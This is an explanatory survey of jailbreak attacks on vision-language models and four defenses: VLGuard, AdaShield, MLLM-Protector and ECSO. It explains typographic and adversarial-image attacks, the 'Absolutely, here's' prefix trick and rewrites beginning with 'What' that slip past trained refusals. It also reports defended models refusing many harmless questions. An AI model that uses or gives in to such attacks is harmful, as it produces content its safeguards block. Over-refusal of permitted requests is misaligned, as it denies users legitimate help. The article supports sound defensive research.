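# Safety fine-tuning and prompt-based defenses for vision-language models: VLGuard, AdaShield, ECSO and MLLM-Protector

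## How images get past a model's refusals, and how defenses are measured

VLGuard, AdaShield, MLLM-Protector and ECSO, which all appeared in 2024, are methods for keeping vision-language models from answering harmful requests. A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder, so it takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. Its developers usually start from a text-only model that already refuses harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making a weapon. During 2023 several research groups showed that those refusals often fail when an image contains the request or merely accompanies it. Researchers call an input that defeats a model's refusals a jailbreak.

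### Why refusals learned on text need not cover images

Most open vision-language models have the same three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A projection layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The base language model (the text-only model the developers started from) then processes the converted picture and the typed text as one sequence and writes the answer. Developers train different parts in different models. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in most of the experiments below, they kept the encoder fixed and trained the projection layer together with the base model, Vicuna. For MiniGPT-4, they trained only the projection layer.

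The base model learned to refuse from text examples. Later training on images typically uses captions and questions about pictures, which teach the model that a photograph of a bomb relates to bombs, but not that it should refuse some questions about the photograph. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) described the vectors produced from images as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with text. They compared the internal representations of harmless and prohibited questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were far apart when the questions were typed but overlapped when the same questions were shown as pictures of text. A third model, CogVLM, did not separate them in any format, so the explanation may not fit every architecture.

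In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, the paper that introduced VLGuard, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only examples of harmful requests and refusals. The model's rate of compliance with typed harmful instructions in a standard test fell from 6.45% to zero, but when the harmful requests came as pictures of text, the rate only fell from 90.4% to 87.0%.

Training on images can also weaken the refusals that the base model had. Vicuna answered 9.5% of one set of unsafe typed questions, and the LLaVA-1.5-7B built on it answered 26.5%. Zong and colleagues traced part of this increase to the training data, in which an automatic filter flagged 247 harmful samples, but retraining without those samples only lowered the rate to 22.5%. Changes to the base model can't fully explain why images get past refusals, because MiniGPT-4 keeps its base model frozen and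 is still vulnerable. On a version built on the well-aligned Llama 2 Chat, Gong and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers from 23.8% to 82.6% by moving the requests from text into images.

### Structure-based attacks

The simpler family of attacks puts harmful content in the image where a person could see it, either as readable text or as a generated scene. The AdaShield paper calls these structure-based attacks. One kind, the typographic attack, writes the harmful request into the image and keeps the typed prompt harmless. Such attacks need no access to the model's internals and very little computation.

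Gong and colleagues tested FigStep, a typographic attack from November 2023, on six open models with 500 questions covering ten forbidden topics. On average, the models gave prohibited answers to 44.8% of the questions when they were typed and 82.5% when they came through FigStep. The attack added less than two points on one version of MiniGPT-4, which already complied with 83.4% of the typed questions. The scoring favored the attacker because the team tried every question five times and counted a success if any answer was harmful.

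*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test that separates the effect of words in an image from that of pictures. It has 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and pairs each question with three images, for a total of 5,040 pairs. The first image is a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, the second shows the question's key phrase in plain lettering, and the third shows the picture with the lettering below it. Later papers label these types SD, OCR and SD+OCR. The typed question refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing.

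The averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B need careful reading because they include five scenarios on political opinions and legal, financial or health advice, where the benchmark expects the model to abstain or add a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 failed at least 79% of those questions even without an image. The right-hand column below leaves them out and gives the unweighted average of the published results for the other eight scenarios, which include fraud, hate speech and malware.

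| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers, all 13 scenarios | Unsafe answers, 8 scenarios of direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| SD | 45.4% | 16.1% |
| OCR | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| SD+OCR | 72.1% | 55.6% |

Readable words account for nearly all of an image's effect on refusals. Adding a generated picture raises the attack success rate by about five points over text alone, and by almost nothing when the image already contains the words.

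### Optimized attacks

The other family of attacks uses numerical search to alter pixels until the model complies. The resulting image may look like noise, or like an ordinary photograph with faint interference. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) searched for an image that made a model more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. The image was universal, meaning it weakened refusals across many requests, including requests for kinds of harm absent from the 66 sentences.

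A budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how far the search may depart from the original picture:

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x_adv is the altered one, and the bound applies to the largest change in any single color value. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. Qi and colleagues used budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also ran the search with no limit. On MiniGPT-4, requests for attacks on social groups succeeded 26.2% of the time with an ordinary image, 61.5% with a budget of 16/255 and 78.5% with no limit.

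Images suit this kind of search because pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can compute which small change helps most, whereas text can change only by whole tokens. When the same team searched for a text string instead, it used about 12 times the computation and got a weaker attack.

These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker had the weights of the target model. Someone attacking a closed model must use a transferred attack, making the image on another model and hoping it also works on the target. Qi and colleagues compared the two by measuring how often models continued provocative text with something toxic. For a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat, the share of toxic continuations rose from 9.2% to 52.3% with an image made on that model, but only to 17.9% and 20.6% with images made on two other models.

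In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 models. The images always jailbroke the model they were made on within 500 search steps, whether or not its base model had gone through safety training. They had almost no effect on other models unless the two were near copies, for instance with the same starting weights and overlapping training data. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong transfer using a method that keeps the image from fitting one model too closely, which weakens the earlier finding.

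FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and the universal images are early work in the field. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe newer attacks that split the harmful intent between image and text, spread it over the frames of a video, or optimize an image and a text together into a reusable pair. In 36 of the 65 studies they tabulate, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and in 16 the attacker has full access. They find that safety training is still commonly strongest for text, the same weakness models had in 2023.

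### Scoring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(v,t)\in D} J\big(F(v,t)\big)$$

D is the set of harmful test inputs, each an image v with a text t, and F(v,t) is the model's answer. J is the judge, which outputs 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. ECSO's evaluation instead uses the harmless rate, the share of answers the judge labels harmless. This rate equals one minus the ASR if the same judge labels every answer either harmful or harmless.

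Zong and colleagues searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none, with a safety classifier as a cross-check. AdaShield's evaluation also matches refusal phrases, while ECSO's uses GPT-4 to judge answers. Phrase matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts a muddled, useless answer as a successful attack, even though a judge that assessed the content would consider it harmless.

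FigStep's published success rate against the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 varies with how the answers are judged. Gong and colleagues read the answers by hand and found 84.0%, while Zong and colleagues matched phrases and found 90.4%. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which compares attacks and defenses under common conditions, reported 84% with GPT-4 as judge and 50.5% with a classifier released alongside HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The first two teams used different test questions from the third, but both *MMJ-Bench* figures are for the same attack on the same questions.

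The gap persists when Weng and colleagues average over six undefended models:

| Input | ASR, GPT-4 as judge | ASR, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | 0.292 | 0.226 |
| Blank image | 0.445 | 0.399 |
| FigStep | 0.517 | 0.251 |
| MM-SafetyBench, SD+OCR | 0.391 | 0.222 |
| Image by the method of Qi and colleagues, no pixel limit, transferred | 0.441 | 0.398 |

FigStep succeeds more often than the optimized image when GPT-4 judges the answers, but less often when the classifier does. Weng and colleagues suspect that models facing FigStep often describe the harmful text in the image without doing what it asks. Their GPT-4 judge received only the answer and was told to flag unsafe content, so it could flag a mere description, which the classifier may not flag. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the near-agreement of the two judges on optimized images, which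 contain no harmful text to describe.

On average, the blank image was as effective as the transferred optimized image, so most of that attack's apparent success does not come from the optimization. InstructBLIP is the clear exception, with an ASR, as scored by the classifier, of 0.105 for the blank image and 0.455 for the optimized one.

A low ASR can also mean that the model failed to read the image. In MMJ-Bench, InstructBLIP often repeated FigStep's text, and MiniGPT-4 responded that it could not generate images, yet both scored as fairly robust. Liu and colleagues noticed this problem in 2023 and proposed reporting a refusal rate next to the ASR, because a model that recognizes harmful requests should have a low ASR and a high refusal rate. None of the models they tested had both. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores the reliability of a model's responses separately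 from their risk, but there is still no common standard. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists standardized evaluation among the field's future tasks.

### Checking what a defense costs

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a defense also needs tests with harmless input. MM-Vet tests ordinary ability with 218 questions about images that call on six skills: recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and arithmetic. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the average.

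XSTest measures over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. It contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that use similar words, such as how to "shoot" a photo or "kill" a Python process. Safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna answered 74.0% of the safe questions and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2%, so the image training that made the model less safe also made it refuse fewer harmless requests. XSTest contains only text, so it can't detect whether a defense makes a model refuse harmless images.

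VLGuard changes the model's weights, AdaShield adds to the prompt, MLLM-Protector has separate models screen the answer, and ECSO has the model check its own answer.

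## Making the model refuse at the start: VLGuard and AdaShield

VLGuard is based on the view that training a language model on images makes it forget some of its refusals, and that removing harmful samples from the training data only partly prevents this. Removing them worked better for the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 than for the 7B version. Vicuna-13B answered 5.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 10.0%, and the 13B model retrained on the cleaned data answered 6.5%. But when Zong and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", the retrained model complied with 63.5% of harmful instructions, compared with 49.8% for Vicuna.

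Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, reject forgetting as the main cause and blame image input itself. They plotted the internal representations of safe and unsafe requests in three LLaVA models. The two groups were separate when the models received only text but mixed when an image was added. Forgetting seems to explain the extra compliance with typed requests, and image input the much larger failures on pictures. Under either explanation, safety training needs to include harmful requests paired with images.

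### VLGuard's data and training

VLGuard has 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images from five existing collections: personal photographs, hateful memes, political memes, deceptive advertisements, and pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judge whether each image was harmful. For a harmful image, GPT-4V wrote one instruction and a refusal that explained the harm. For a safe image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer and a harmful request with a refusal. This produced about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. Because each safe image appears with both kinds of request, a model cannot learn the right response from the picture alone.

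The VLGuard paper gives 977 harmful and 1,023 safe training images in its main text, but an appendix table gives the reverse. The image counts for the table's nine subcategories of harm add up to 1,023, so the table is probably right. GPT-4V's labels are also imperfect. One member of the team judged 100 samples without seeing the labels, and those judgments matched the labels on 81 of them.

The team fine-tuned models on the data in two ways. Post-hoc fine-tuning trains a finished model further on VLGuard plus 5,000 samples from the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the original data and repeats the model's last stage of training. For LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard makes up only 0.3% of the data in that stage.

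| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, ASR | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VLGuard harmful images, ASR | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard safe images with harmful requests, ASR | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Typed harmful instructions with "Absolutely, here's", ASR | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Unsafe XSTest questions answered | 26.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered | 91.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

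The FigStep result is the most impressive because VLGuard contains no FigStep images, though its memes and advertisements do train the model on harmful text in pictures. The effect was weaker on MiniGPT-v2, which still answered 10% to 12% of the requests about harmful images. Three human raters compared answers to 30 safe requests from before and after training and preferred the tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B 50% to 55% of the time, so answer quality seems to have held up. However, the tuned models refuse about ten percentage points more of the harmless questions (last row of the table).

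Without the ordinary samples, the model would refuse many more safe questions. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of the safe XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples restored this to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only samples from the Alpaca dataset worked just as well (81.1%). The average score on two ordinary image-question benchmarks barely changed in any of these runs, so a team that checked only such benchmarks would have missed the over-refusal.

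Including images in the safety data also matters. After training on text-only safety data, which barely helped against FigStep, the model still answered 56.6% of the requests about VLGuard's harmful images. A few hundred images were enough to stop most typed harmful instructions, but resistance to the "Absolutely, here's" trick kept improving as the team added more. The training doesn't have to cover every kind of harm. A model trained on 500 images, none of them about privacy, still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test.

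### A larger training set that failed

Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-Protector*, tried safety fine-tuning with about 20 times as many examples and got the opposite result. They started from SafeRLHF, a text dataset of malicious questions with answers labeled harmful or harmless. For each question, they generated a picture and made an image of its key words, and they used the harmless answers as training targets. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on the resulting set of about 60,000 image-text pairs.

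On six scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, the average attack success rate rose from 61.1% to 63.6% for images of text, and from 61.1% to 65.8% for pictures with text. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a marginal gain in safety. Performance on ordinary tasks fell sharply, with accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, dropping from 62.0% to 49.2% and the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 19.5. They concluded that images vary too much for this kind of training to cover, and turned to screening answers instead.

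VLGuard's results make that conclusion hard to accept in general. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, and the ASR fell from 48.8% to 0.6% with either recipe. The training sets differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap. First, VLGuard's targets are explicit refusals written by a model that was given the image, whereas SafeRLHF's harmless answers came from a text model and need not be refusals. Second, VLGuard pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same picture. Third, Zong and colleagues mixed in ordinary data, while Pi and colleagues describe a set made only of malicious questions, which would also help explain the loss of ordinary ability. Neither team trained on the other's data, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

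### Does VLGuard teach a model to recognize harm?

Chen and colleagues suspected that VLGuard-trained models had partly learned to react to how requests are worded. More than 80% of the safe questions in VLGuard begin with "What", and every request that begins with "Share" is harmful. A model can therefore reduce its training error by linking "What" with answering and "Share" with refusing, regardless of the rest of the request.

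To test this, they rewrote VLGuard's harmful test requests so that each began with "What". One rewrite per request raised the mixed model's ASR from 0.2% to 24.7%. When they tried three rewrites per request and counted a success if any of them worked, the ASR reached 55.0% for the mixed model and 46.8% for the post-hoc model. Paraphrases that did not begin with "What" had little effect. The shortcut also made the mixed model refuse harmless questions. When these began with "Share", it refused 91.8% of them, up from 4.5%, while the untrained model's refusal rate stayed at 0.4%. Blanking out single words gave further evidence of the shortcut. Without "What", the model became much more likely to refuse a harmful request, and without "Share" it became less likely to refuse a harmless one.

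The attack rates may be too high, because the judge did not assess harm. It checked only whether each answer that wasn't a refusal was a clear and detailed response to the question. If a rewrite softened the request, a harmless answer would still count as a successful attack. The training also gave some protection against the three rewrites, which succeeded against the original LLaVA 90.3% of the time. On FigStep, the rewrites raised the ASR from zero to 20% for the mixed model and 28% for the post-hoc model, compared with 86% for the original. All the FigStep figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of only about 50 questions.

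Over-refusal does not depend on the trigger word. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 14.7%, the post-hoc model 60.4% and the mixed model 68.7%. On VLGuard's own harmless questions, the two trained models refused less than 5%. This is the strongest evidence against the "(almost) no cost" in the title of Zong and colleagues' paper, because the trained models refuse few harmless questions that resemble their training data but can refuse many that don't.

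As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain content instead of teaching it to refuse. They write both approaches as the same problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_u for the harmful examples and D_r for the ordinary ones, and γ sets the balance between them. In VLGuard training, the loss ℓ_u is high when the model gives a low probability to the written refusal. In RMU, the better of the two unlearning methods they tried, it becomes

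$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u} \left\| M_\theta(x) - c\,v \right\|_2^2$$

where M_θ(x) is the model's internal representation of a harmful example, v is a random vector and c is a scaling constant. Training pushes the representation of harmful material toward noise. There is no refusal text to imitate, so the model has less opportunity to connect refusals with particular opening words.

After RMU, the three-rewrite attack succeeded 10.2% of the time, and "Share" made the model refuse 7.6% of harmless questions. Accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. But the model refused only 4.8% of the original harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. A person who asks for something dangerous gets an off-topic reply with no explanation, and Zong and colleagues' phrase matching would score the model as almost completely unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested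 only 7B and 13B models, so it is unknown whether larger ones learn the same shortcuts from VLGuard.

### AdaShield's fixed prompt

AdaShield leaves the weights alone and adds a written warning to the user's request, so it also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a web service. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, first wrote one fixed prompt, called AdaShield-S, following four rules:

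1. Have the model examine the image for harmful text or objects.
2. Have it check step by step, looking at the image first and then at the image and instruction together.
3. State exactly how to respond to a harmful request, by answering "I am sorry".
4. Tell it to carry out the instruction if the request is harmless.

The third rule made the largest difference to the measured ASR. When Wang and colleagues replaced the required phrase with a general instruction not to engage, the ASR on FigStep rose from zero to 80.8% for CogVLM and from 26.1% to 62.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the fourth rule, which protects ordinary use, lowered CogVLM's MM-Vet score from 45.9 to 14.3. Support for the second rule is mixed. Checking only the image cut LLaVA's ASR on FigStep to 0.2%, compared with 26.1% for the full prompt, but the full prompt did better on average across both models and both attacks.

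This scoring is partly circular, because the prompt instructs the model to say "I am sorry" and the scoring method searches for that phrase. When Guo and colleagues told models to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question, the measured ASR on FigStep fell to nearly zero, even though the instruction did nothing to stop the models from answering. Wang and colleagues also had GPT judge the content of the answers. By that measure, the fixed prompt reduced LLaVA's ASR on FigStep from 87.2% to 35.6%, so it does prevent many harmful answers.

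### Choosing a prompt for each request

The fixed prompt did poorly on subjects such as legal, financial and health advice, where a model needs more specific rules. AdaShield-A therefore builds a collection of prompts in five steps:

1. The target model receives a malicious request, and the system checks whether the answer is harmful.
2. If it is, a second language model, the defender (Vicuna-13B), reads the failed prompt and the harmful answer and writes a better prompt, using safety rules for that subject.
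3. The target model tries again with the new prompt, and phrase matching decides whether it refused.
4. If it did not, the defender receives the new failure and revises the prompt again.
5. The system tests each successful prompt on other malicious requests, has GPT-4 rephrase the ones that generalize, and stores the versions that still work.

The test in step five is lenient, since a prompt passes if its ASR on the other requests is below 80%. Each stored prompt stays linked to the request that produced it. When a new request arrives, CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors, encodes its picture and its text. The system joins the two vectors into one, z, and compares it with the vector z_i of every stored request:

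$$i^* = \arg\max_i \cos(z, z_i), \qquad \text{add prompt } P_{i^*} \text{ only if } \cos(z, z_{i^*}) > 0.7$$

If no stored request is similar enough, the system treats the new one as harmless and adds nothing. The table gives phrase-matching ASRs for the two attacks and MM-Vet scores out of 100. The MM-SafetyBench column covers all 13 scenarios.

| Model | Added prompt | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | MM-Vet |
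|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.8% | 70.5% | 36.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 24.4% | 26.1% | 35.2 |
| | AdaShield-A | 15.2% | 10.5% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 83.6% | 85.2% | 50.0 |
| | AdaShield-S | 16.1% | 0% | 45.9 |
| | AdaShield-A | 1.4% | 0% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | None | 65.8% | 95.7% | 14.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield-A | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

The results on MiniGPT-v2 are weak evidence for the method. The fixed prompt made the model useless on ordinary questions. The fall from 95.7% on FigStep also means little, because even with no defense, the GPT check found harmful content in only 3.3% of the model's answers.

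AdaShield-A avoids most of the loss in usefulness, apparently because it usually adds no prompt to ordinary questions. Choosing the best prompt for each request matters less: with a randomly chosen prompt from the collection, LLaVA's ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 18.2%, only three points worse than with the best match. The method therefore depends heavily on the similarity threshold, and the tests made attacks easy to detect. The stored requests came from the same two benchmarks as the test requests, and FigStep uses the same typed instruction every time, so the typed half of a new FigStep attack always matches that of a stored one exactly. An attack with a new format could fall below the threshold, and AdaShield-A would then add no defense prompt.

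Wang and colleagues tested prompts on MM-SafetyBench subjects they weren't developed on. With prompts developed only on common crimes and abuses, LLaVA's ASR on the professional and political subjects was 27.4%, compared with 16.8% when the prompts covered all subjects. Prompts were also less effective on models they weren't developed for. LLaVA's ASR on FigStep was 25.4% with prompts developed for CogVLM, about the same as with the fixed prompt.

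### Over-refusal and context

Guo and colleagues tested VLGuard and AdaShield-S for over-refusal. They asked the defended models to describe safe images from the VLGuard dataset and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions reworded to remove the harm. The models often refused in both tests. The team acknowledges that some of the reworded questions make no sense without their original image, so the refusals to describe safe images are clearer evidence. The experiment did not include AdaShield-A, which has a threshold meant to prevent over-refusal.

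A newer benchmark, *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tests AdaShield-A on three-turn dialogues about images instead of single requests. Each dialogue has a safe and an unsafe version. The harmful purpose emerges gradually in some dialogues, while in others the user states it at the start and then asks innocent-looking questions that serve it. For example, a user asks where best to push someone off a cliff, then asks which rocks might give way.

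They applied AdaShield-A to Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model than those in the original experiments. In the dialogues that open with a harmful purpose, its average safety score rose from 2.87 to 3.89 out of 5, and its helpfulness on the safe versions barely changed (3.65 and 3.64). But when the team asked it to pick the user's intention from four options, its accuracy on the unsafe dialogues fell from 76.2% to 51.3%. They interpret this as the model answering more conservatively without understanding intent better. The added warning may also have interfered with the multiple-choice test, since it is an instruction to refuse when the model sees something harmful, and a refusal is not one of the four options.

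## Checking the answer after it is written: MLLM-Protector and ECSO

MLLM-Protector and ECSO let the vision-language model answer first and then check the answer for harm. Both rely on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing a safe one. An attacker can hide a request in a picture, but an answer that complies is usually in plain words that a judge can read. For MLLM-Protector, Pi and colleagues trained two extra language models, one to judge answers and one to rewrite them. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (ECSO), Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave both jobs to the vision-language model itself.

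### How an image changes the likelier answer

Pi and colleagues first measured how an image shifts a model's preference between safe and harmful answers. For each question in six MM-SafetyBench scenarios, they prepared one harmless and one harmful answer and computed the perplexity of both:

$$\text{PPL}(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p(a_k \mid v, t, a_{<k})\right)$$

Here a is the prepared answer, L is its length in tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the image v, the text t and the preceding tokens. A lower perplexity means the model is more likely to write that answer.

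When the questions were given as text, harmless answers were more likely than harmful ones, with an average perplexity of 1.24 against 1.93. With SD+OCR images, the order reversed in all six scenarios, with averages of 1.99 for harmless answers and 1.60 for harmful ones. Pi and colleagues compare images to a foreign language, because models that learned to refuse in English defend poorly against attacks in other languages. After their own attempt at safety fine-tuning failed, they left the vision-language model unchanged and worked on its output.

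### MLLM-Protector's detector and detoxifier

To make the harm detector, they took the text model OpenLLaMA-3B and replaced its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single score. The detector reads only the answer and never receives the image or the question. They trained it with the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h_i \log \phi(a_i) + (1-h_i)\log\big(1-\phi(a_i)\big)\Big]$$

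N is the number of training answers, φ(a_i) is the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for answer a_i, and h_i is the correct label, 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful. The loss is close to zero when the score matches the label and rises steeply as the score approaches the wrong label.

If the detector flags an answer, a second model, the detoxifier, rewrites it. The detoxifier is a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to take the typed question and the harmful answer and produce a harmless answer to the same question. Pi and colleagues preferred rewriting to a stock refusal because they wanted replies to stay relevant to the user's question.

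Most of the training data was about 300,000 labeled answers from SafeRLHF. To cover more subjects, the team had ChatGPT write Safe-Harm-10K, about 10,000 questions on hate speech, physical harm, malware, pornography, fraud and privacy, each with one harmless and one harmful answer. They also trained the detector on 50,000 answers from LLaVA's ordinary training conversations, labeled harmless. In the examples they wrote for ChatGPT to imitate, every harmless answer is a refusal, usually with a reason, so the detoxifier probably learned mostly to refuse politely and explain why, at least on these subjects.

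The table gives the average attack success rate over the six scenarios for LLaVA-7B. The first four rows are from MM-SafetyBench.

| Input | Without MLLM-Protector | With MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| SD | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| OCR | 61.1% | 6.7% |
| SD+OCR | 61.1% | 13.1% |
| FigStep | 79.3% | 6.3% |

Pornography accounts for many of the attacks that still succeed in the SD+OCR row. Its ASR only fell from 53.2% to 42.2% there, while for plain lettering on the same subject it fell to 7.3%. The detector never receives the image, so the answers must have been harder to flag. Pi and colleagues do not explain the gap. The good results elsewhere also come mostly from familiar subjects, because five of the six test scenarios cover the same subjects as Safe-Harm-10K.

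Performance on ordinary questions changed little. LLaVA-7B's accuracy on GQA fell by 1.2 points, and its MM-Vet score rose by 0.4. The 13B model's accuracy on GQA fell by 2.2 points.

On held-out data that combined Safe-Harm-10K with ordinary image conversations, the detector classified 99.9% of harmful answers correctly but only 84.9% of harmless ones. At that rate, if 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, the detector would flag all 10 along with about 149 harmless answers, and the detoxifier would rewrite all of them without seeing the image. The small loss on GQA suggests that false alarms are less common on short factual answers, or that rewriting often leaves those answers intact. The 84.9% figure also combines ordinary conversations with the refusals in Safe-Harm-10K, and a false alarm on a refusal does little damage.

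A bigger detector would not help much. Accuracy on harmless answers was 81.6% with GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) and 86.9% with LLaMA-7B. The narrow gap supports the premise that judging answers is easy enough for a small model, but even the largest detector flagged about one harmless answer in eight.

### The two observations behind ECSO

Gou and colleagues wanted to use the safety training that the vision-language model already had. They began with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests paired with harmless pictures. The requests make sense on their own, so the team could test the models with and without the pictures. With the pictures, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, while Qwen-VL-Chat did better. Without them, all five gave harmless answers nearly 100% of the time. The pictures were harmless, so this supports Guo and colleagues' view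 that image input itself weakens refusals.

The second observation was that the models could recognize harmful answers they might have written themselves. Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, labeling them with GPT-4 and then checking them by hand. LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 95.0% of them correctly, and the other four models between 86.9% and 96.6%. Accuracy was about the same with or without the image. Judging the answer worked better than judging the image and question, for which LLaVA's accuracy was only 75.6%.

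The test was easy, though, because a model could score well by separating everyday subjects from criminal ones. All the safe answers came from ordinary LLaVA conversations, and all the unsafe ones came from MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe. The test had no harmless answers to questions that only sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

### ECSO's four steps

ECSO uses the same model F, with weights θ, up to four times:

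$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{y} &= F_\theta(v,\, t) && \text{first answer}\\
s &= F_\theta\big(v,\, P_{\text{det}}(t, \tilde{y})\big) && \text{self-check}\\
c &= F_\theta\big(v,\, P_{\text{trans}}(t)\big) && \text{caption}\\
y &= F_\theta\big(\text{null},\, P_{\text{gen}}(c, t)\big) && \text{new answer}
\end{aligned}$$

As before, v is the image and t the typed text. Each P is a prompt template, and "null" means that the model receives no image. Suppose the image shows a phrase naming a crime and the typed text asks for the steps of the activity in the picture:

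1. The model answers as usual, and may well write out the steps.
2. The model receives the image, the typed text and its own answer, and must say yes or no to whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the first answer.
3. If it says yes, the model describes the image with the user's request in view. The description will normally quote the phrase.
4. The model answers the request again from the description alone, with an instruction to do so in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" way. The name of the crime is now ordinary text, and the base language model learned to refuse such requests as text.

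The caption depends on the request because a general description may leave out what the user needs. In one example, the user asks about the positions of two elephants. A caption written for that question mentions the positions and leads to the right answer, while a generic caption does not.

### What ECSO achieved

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios of direct harm. The table shows average harmless rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so higher is safer.

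| Input | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| OCR | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| SD+OCR | 48.8% | 86.4% |

Two of these figures are corrected from the published ones. The paper gives averages before ECSO of 31.7% for OCR and 32.1% for SD+OCR, but its results for the eight scenarios average 48.1% and 48.8%. The corrected averages match its stated gains of 42.2 and 37.6 points. They are also closer to the harmless rate of about 44% that Liu and colleagues' results imply for SD+OCR.

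With SD+OCR images, ECSO raised the other four models' rates from 43.9–54.0% to 78.5–85.3%. LLaVA's rate with ECSO was higher than the 81.9% it achieved on text-only questions. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to be harmless and ethical, which the text-only test did not include.

The ECSO paper treats removing the image as the key to the method, but its ablation gives mixed support. Restoring the image alongside the caption in the last step lowered LLaVA's harmless rate on VLSafe from 91.8% to 85.6%. ECSO had raised the rate on this test by 71.3 points, and 65.1 points of that gain remained with the image present. Most of the gain on VLSafe must therefore come from the caption, the safety instruction or a second attempt after the self-check. The drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image.

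Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, found further evidence that ECSO's effect doesn't come only from removing harmful image content. They tested ECSO on recent commercial and open models with harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. ECSO did almost nothing when the request came without an image. When they attached an unrelated or even blank image, it prevented many of the harmful answers, though the effect varied widely between models. They suggest this is because ECSO's later steps run only when there is an image.

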